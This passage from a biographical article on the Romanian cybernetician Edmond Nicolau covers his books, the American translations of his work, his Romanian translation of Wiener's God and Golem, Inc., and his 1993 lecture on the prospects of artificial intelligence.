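In the 1990s Nicolau moved closer to Odobleja's admirers. The businessman Iosif Constantin Drăgan organised the Oradea and Palma conferences where Otlăcan knew Nicolau, and Nicolau spoke at both. In Palma, in July 1995, he presented Drăgan's book *Odobleja. The Birth of Generalized Cybernetics on Romanian Soil*. Drăgan's foundation and Nicolau's own Odobleja academy were two of the three organisers, so the presentation is weak evidence of what he thought of the book's argument.

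However, a plenary lecture Nicolau gave in Oradea suggests that he may not have believed cybernetics began with Odobleja. He spoke on the state of artificial intelligence at a conference on 15–16 November 1993 marking fifteen years since Odobleja's death. Otlăcan, who went through the published proceedings, notes that he made no reference to the "cybernetics" (her quotation marks) of Odobleja's book. In the passages she quotes, he discusses Turing and Wiener. Nicolau may have doubted Odobleja's importance and been too polite to say so at a commemoration, or he may have kept to his subject, but the conference was an obvious occasion to credit Odobleja with founding cybernetics if he believed it.

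## Books, translations and public statements on thinking machines

When Nicolau lectured in Oradea in 1993, he had been writing about cybernetics for thirty-five years. His earliest traceable piece on the subject is *Cibernetica și lingvistica* ("Cybernetics and Linguistics"), an article in a journal from the Academy's press (Nicolau, 1958). Cybernetics was only just becoming respectable at the time.

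### Ten books with dates

Otlăcan's CRIFST article gives a total of seventy books, including those Nicolau coordinated. A coordinator plans a volume and assembles other people's chapters, so Nicolau may have written only a small part of some of these books. The French national library (BnF) page *Edmond Nicolau (1922-1996)* lists four works, and other sources add six more with dates.

| Year | Title | Co-author | Probable readers | Listed by |
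|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | *Cibernetica* ("Cybernetics") | Bălăceanu-Stolnici | General public | Filip |
| 1966 | *Introducere în lingvistica matematică* ("Introduction to Mathematical Linguistics") | Solomon Marcus, Sorin Stati | Students | CRIFST |
| 1967 | *Elemente de neurocibernetică* ("Elements of Neurocybernetics") | Bălăceanu-Stolnici | Students, specialists | Petcu |
| 1971 | *Les fondements cybernétiques de l'activité nerveuse* | Bălăceanu-Stolnici | Doctors | BnF |
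| 1972 | *Personalitatea umană, o interpretare cibernetică* ("Human Personality, a Cybernetic Interpretation") | Bălăceanu-Stolnici | General public | BnF |
| 1972 | A polyglot dictionary of electronics and telecommunications | Not known | Engineers, translators | BnF |
| 1980 | *Cibernetica și progresul societății* ("Cybernetics and the Progress of Society") | Not known | General public | Petcu |
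| 1981 | *Scurtă istorie a creației științifice și tehnice românești* ("A Short History of Romanian Scientific and Technical Creation") | Not known | General public | Petcu |
| 1987 | *100 de oameni de știință și inventatori români* ("100 Romanian Scientists and Inventors") | Not known | General public | Petcu |
| 1989 | *Adaptive Arrays* | Probably Dragoș Zaharia | Engineers | BnF |

The intended readership of these books is mostly a guess based on their titles. *Human Personality* is the hardest to judge, but its publisher, Junimea in Iași, was mainly a literary house, which suggests it was meant for general readers. The Paris monograph of 1971 is the only other book whose publisher or series is known.

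Petcu dates *Cibernetica* to 1967, while Filip dates it to 1961. She may have meant a second edition, or she may have repeated the year of *Elements of Neurocybernetics*, the next book in her list. For the first edition, 1961 fits better, since an American version of a work by the same two authors is dated 1963.

Petcu also lists Bălăceanu-Stolnici as the sole author of all four of his books with Nicolau. Filip and the BnF together show that Nicolau co-wrote three of them, so he probably contributed to the fourth, *Elements of Neurocybernetics*. Because Petcu tends to leave out co-authors, the three books from the 1980s that she lists under Nicolau may not be his alone either. She adds that the Paris monograph came out in Portuguese in 1974. Bălăceanu-Stolnici was an associate professor in Porto Alegre and belonged to the Brazilian cybernetics society, so this edition may owe more to his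 contacts than to Nicolau's.

Nicolau wrote the 1966 textbook with a mathematician, Marcus, and a linguist, Stati. Mathematical linguistics describes a language by exact rules. An invented grammar might have only two: "the dog sleeps" is a sentence, and putting "Ana knows that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence. These rules produce "Ana knows that the dog sleeps", then "Ana knows that Ana knows that the dog sleeps", and so on. A machine with a small memory can therefore handle infinitely many sentences if someone finds the right rules. Real languages need many rules, and nobody has written a complete set for one.

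*Cybernetics and the Progress of Society* is the only one of the popular books whose contents are even partly known. Petcu cites it for a definition of present-day cybernetics as the study of how a system receives information, processes it and acts on it, and of how complex systems adapt to work better. The part about information is close to Wiener's account of control and communication. Adaptation is also the subject of *Adaptive Arrays*, which the BnF classes under adaptive antennas.

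An adaptive antenna uses feedback to keep out an unwanted station. The two-element antenna from the synthesis example, now used for receiving, cancels a station at 60° when a = j. If the station moves to 90°, its waves reach both elements in step, and the receiver picks up 1 + a = 1 + j, a strength of about 1.4. A fixed antenna would keep picking it up, but an adaptive one measures the unwanted output and subtracts, say, half of it from a. This halves the output, and each repetition halves it again, so after ten rounds the interference is about a thousandth of what it was and a is very close to −1.

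This rule would silence a wanted station just as readily, so practical designs need some way to recognise the wanted signal, such as knowing its direction or a sample of it in advance. This is a standard example and may not be in Nicolau's book. But the book's subject combined his two specialities, and he was sixty-six or sixty-seven when it appeared, so he had not given up antennas for cybernetics.

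### The American versions

Otlăcan counts *Biological and Technical Aspects of Cybernetics* (1963), by Nicolau and Bălăceanu-Stolnici, among Nicolau's most internationally successful books. She lists its publisher as the US Department of Commerce in Washington, an unusual publisher for an international success.

The department's name appeared on government translations from the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS). For example, the title page of *Scientific Conference "Learning Automatic Machines and Information Processing in Organisms"* (Napalkov, 1963) names the department, its Office of Technical Services and JPRS. In the foreword to another report, JPRS stated that the contents did not represent the government's views. Nicolau's 1963 title is very probably a translation of this kind, though only its title page or a catalogue entry could confirm that. It may translate all or part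 of *Cibernetica*, or a different text.

In 1968 JPRS issued a translation of Nicolau's article in *Munca*, the trade unions' newspaper. The catalogue lists it as JPRS report 44433, priced at three dollars. JPRS issued tens of thousands of reports, some of them from daily newspapers, so its choice of the article is not a sign of exceptional quality. The translation shows that somebody in Washington wanted to know what Romanians were doing in cybernetics. Otlăcan gives no sales figures, reviews or citations as evidence of success. The Portuguese edition of the Paris monograph is a better sign of foreign interest.

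### Translating Wiener

In 1969 Nicolau and Lucia Nasta published a Romanian translation of Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book of about a hundred pages that MIT Press had published in 1964. The Norbert Wiener page on Monoskop, an online archive, also lists a Russian translation from 1966 and a Spanish one from 1967. The Russian edition was titled *Tvorets i robot* ("Creator and Robot"), but the Romanian one kept God in its title, *Dumnezeu şi Golem*, even though Romania, like the Soviet Union, was officially atheist.

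A golem in Jewish legend is an unfinished, shapeless man. Wiener asked whether people stand to their machines as God stands to the golem, and took up three matters that bear on religion. The first was learning. A computer had learned draughts (checkers) well enough to beat its programmer, at least for a time. The second was reproduction, since machines can make other machines that work as they do. The third was the ethical question of which tasks people should hand over to machines.

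Wiener's warnings come mainly under the third. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc*, he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer a matter of conjecture. He also feared machines that do exactly what they are told, and retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A machine could pursue a goal just as literally, so its owners would have to know what they really wanted before they switched it on. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, Wiener said that the future would demand ever more of human intelligence and would not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance.

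Nicolau's opinion of Wiener's fears is unknown. Monoskop lists him only as a translator and mentions no preface by him. If he wrote one, it would be the most direct evidence of his opinion. Romanian philosophers had already argued that automation caused mass unemployment only under capitalism, and he could easily have repeated that in a 1969 preface.

### The 1993 lecture

Nicolau gave a lecture in Oradea titled "Artificial intelligence. Present state and prospects". Europa Nova published it in the conference proceedings in 1994, and Otlăcan quotes several passages from it.

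Nicolau began with the test that the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In his version, a machine sits in an opaque enclosure and exchanges telegraph messages with an intelligent person outside. The machine counts as intelligent if that person cannot tell whether the messages come from a human or a machine. Nicolau called this "a test of substitution".

Electrical engineers routinely substitute one circuit for another. If a 10-volt battery feeds two 1,000-ohm resistors in series, there are 5 volts across the second one. No measurement made at the ends of that resistor can distinguish the whole circuit from a 5-volt battery in series with a single 500-ohm resistor. Yet when nothing is connected to them, only the first circuit draws current and warms up. In the same way, a machine that passes the test could replace a person at the end of a telegraph line, but passing would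 not show that it thinks as a person does.

Turing's test was stricter because the judge questioned a hidden person and a hidden machine together and had to say which was which. A judge who could not tell them apart would be right only half the time. With a single hidden partner, a trusting judge might pass almost anything. Nicolau's definition, as Otlăcan quotes it, also sets no length for the conversation. Language models can now pass the stricter version, and people still disagree about whether the models think, much as one would expect from the two circuits.

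Nicolau next claimed that computers could by then pose problems to people. He said this went beyond a thesis of Wiener's, that computing systems can solve problems but cannot formulate them. The claim about computers was true in 1993. Graffiti, a program the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz had developed in the 1980s, produced conjectures about networks of points and lines, and mathematicians published proofs of some of them. Fajtlowicz could be called the real author of the conjectures because he wrote the rules by which the program picked out interesting ones, but he did not know in advance which conjectures it would produce or whether they would be true.

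The attribution to Wiener is less certain, since Otlăcan's quotation gives no source for it. The claim that machines cannot formulate problems also fits poorly with the book that Nicolau had translated, in which a machine outplays its programmer, and with Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, which argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. Wiener may have made the claim somewhere, but it was hardly his main position. It sounds more like Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could not originate anything.

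Nicolau concluded from this one case that there is no basis for setting limits to the development of new fields. That goes too far, since Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of the answer. No progress in computing will remove that limit. Nicolau's conclusion does hold for limits based only on what machines have so far failed to do, and most predictions about artificial intelligence are of that sort.

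Nicolau then compared intelligent machines to aircraft. An aeroplane flies on different principles from a bird, he said, so we need not imagine that intelligent machines will work on the principles of the brain. Strictly speaking, the principle is the same, because both stay up by pushing air downwards with their wings. The mechanisms differ in that a bird's wings also drive it forward, whereas an aeroplane uses a propeller or a jet. With this correction, the comparison still supports his conclusion that a machine may do what a brain does by other means. It is also consistent with the main idea of cybernetics, that the same laws of information and feedback apply to both.

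The comparison raises a problem for his own work on the brain. If intelligent machines need not work like brains, a computer's operating system is no evidence that the nervous system has one. Yet the following year he published a paper on creativity that attributed an operating system to the nervous system. Later developments have only partly supported the comparison. The most successful systems use artificial neural networks, a subject Nicolau taught. Their basic design is borrowed from nerve cells, but they learn by methods that have no known counterpart in the brain.

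Nicolau admitted that computers could not yet compare with the brain in storing information or processing it in parallel. The figures support this. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If each held one bit, an assumption made only for convenience, storing all those bits would have taken about 60,000 hard disks of 200 megabytes, a common size for a personal computer in 1993. The fastest computer that year had about a thousand processors, while the brain has some 86 billion nerve cells.

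Otlăcan quotes his boldest statement, that it was "almost a certainty" that computers might take up creative activity in the nearer or more distant future. The wording is more cautious than it looks, because he called only the possibility almost certain and set no date by which a failure could refute him.

How bold the prediction was also depends on what counts as creative. Graffiti had arguably already made the kind of small advance that Nicolau, in his 1994 paper, counted as creative. But he also thought it essential to create new concepts and propose new areas of research, which is much harder. He returned to the subject in Palma in 1995 in a paper called "Cybernetics and Creativity". He was right on the main point, since computers have gone on to find original proofs in mathematics.

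### Danger from machines

Neither the passages that Otlăcan quotes nor the summaries of the two late papers in which Nicolau discussed creativity mention any danger from intelligent machines. He certainly knew Wiener's warnings about this, having translated them into Romanian a quarter of a century earlier. Censorship does not explain his silence in Oradea either, because it had ended with the fall of the communist government in 1989.

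Nicolau may not have been worried. He expected creative computers and thought it pointless to set limits to new fields, which suggests enthusiasm more than worry. But Otlăcan chose her quotations for a centenary tribute and probably had little reason to include a gloomy one. If Nicolau did write about the dangers, he most likely did so in the rest of the lecture or in *Cybernetics and the Progress of Society*, whose subject would have made them hard to avoid.
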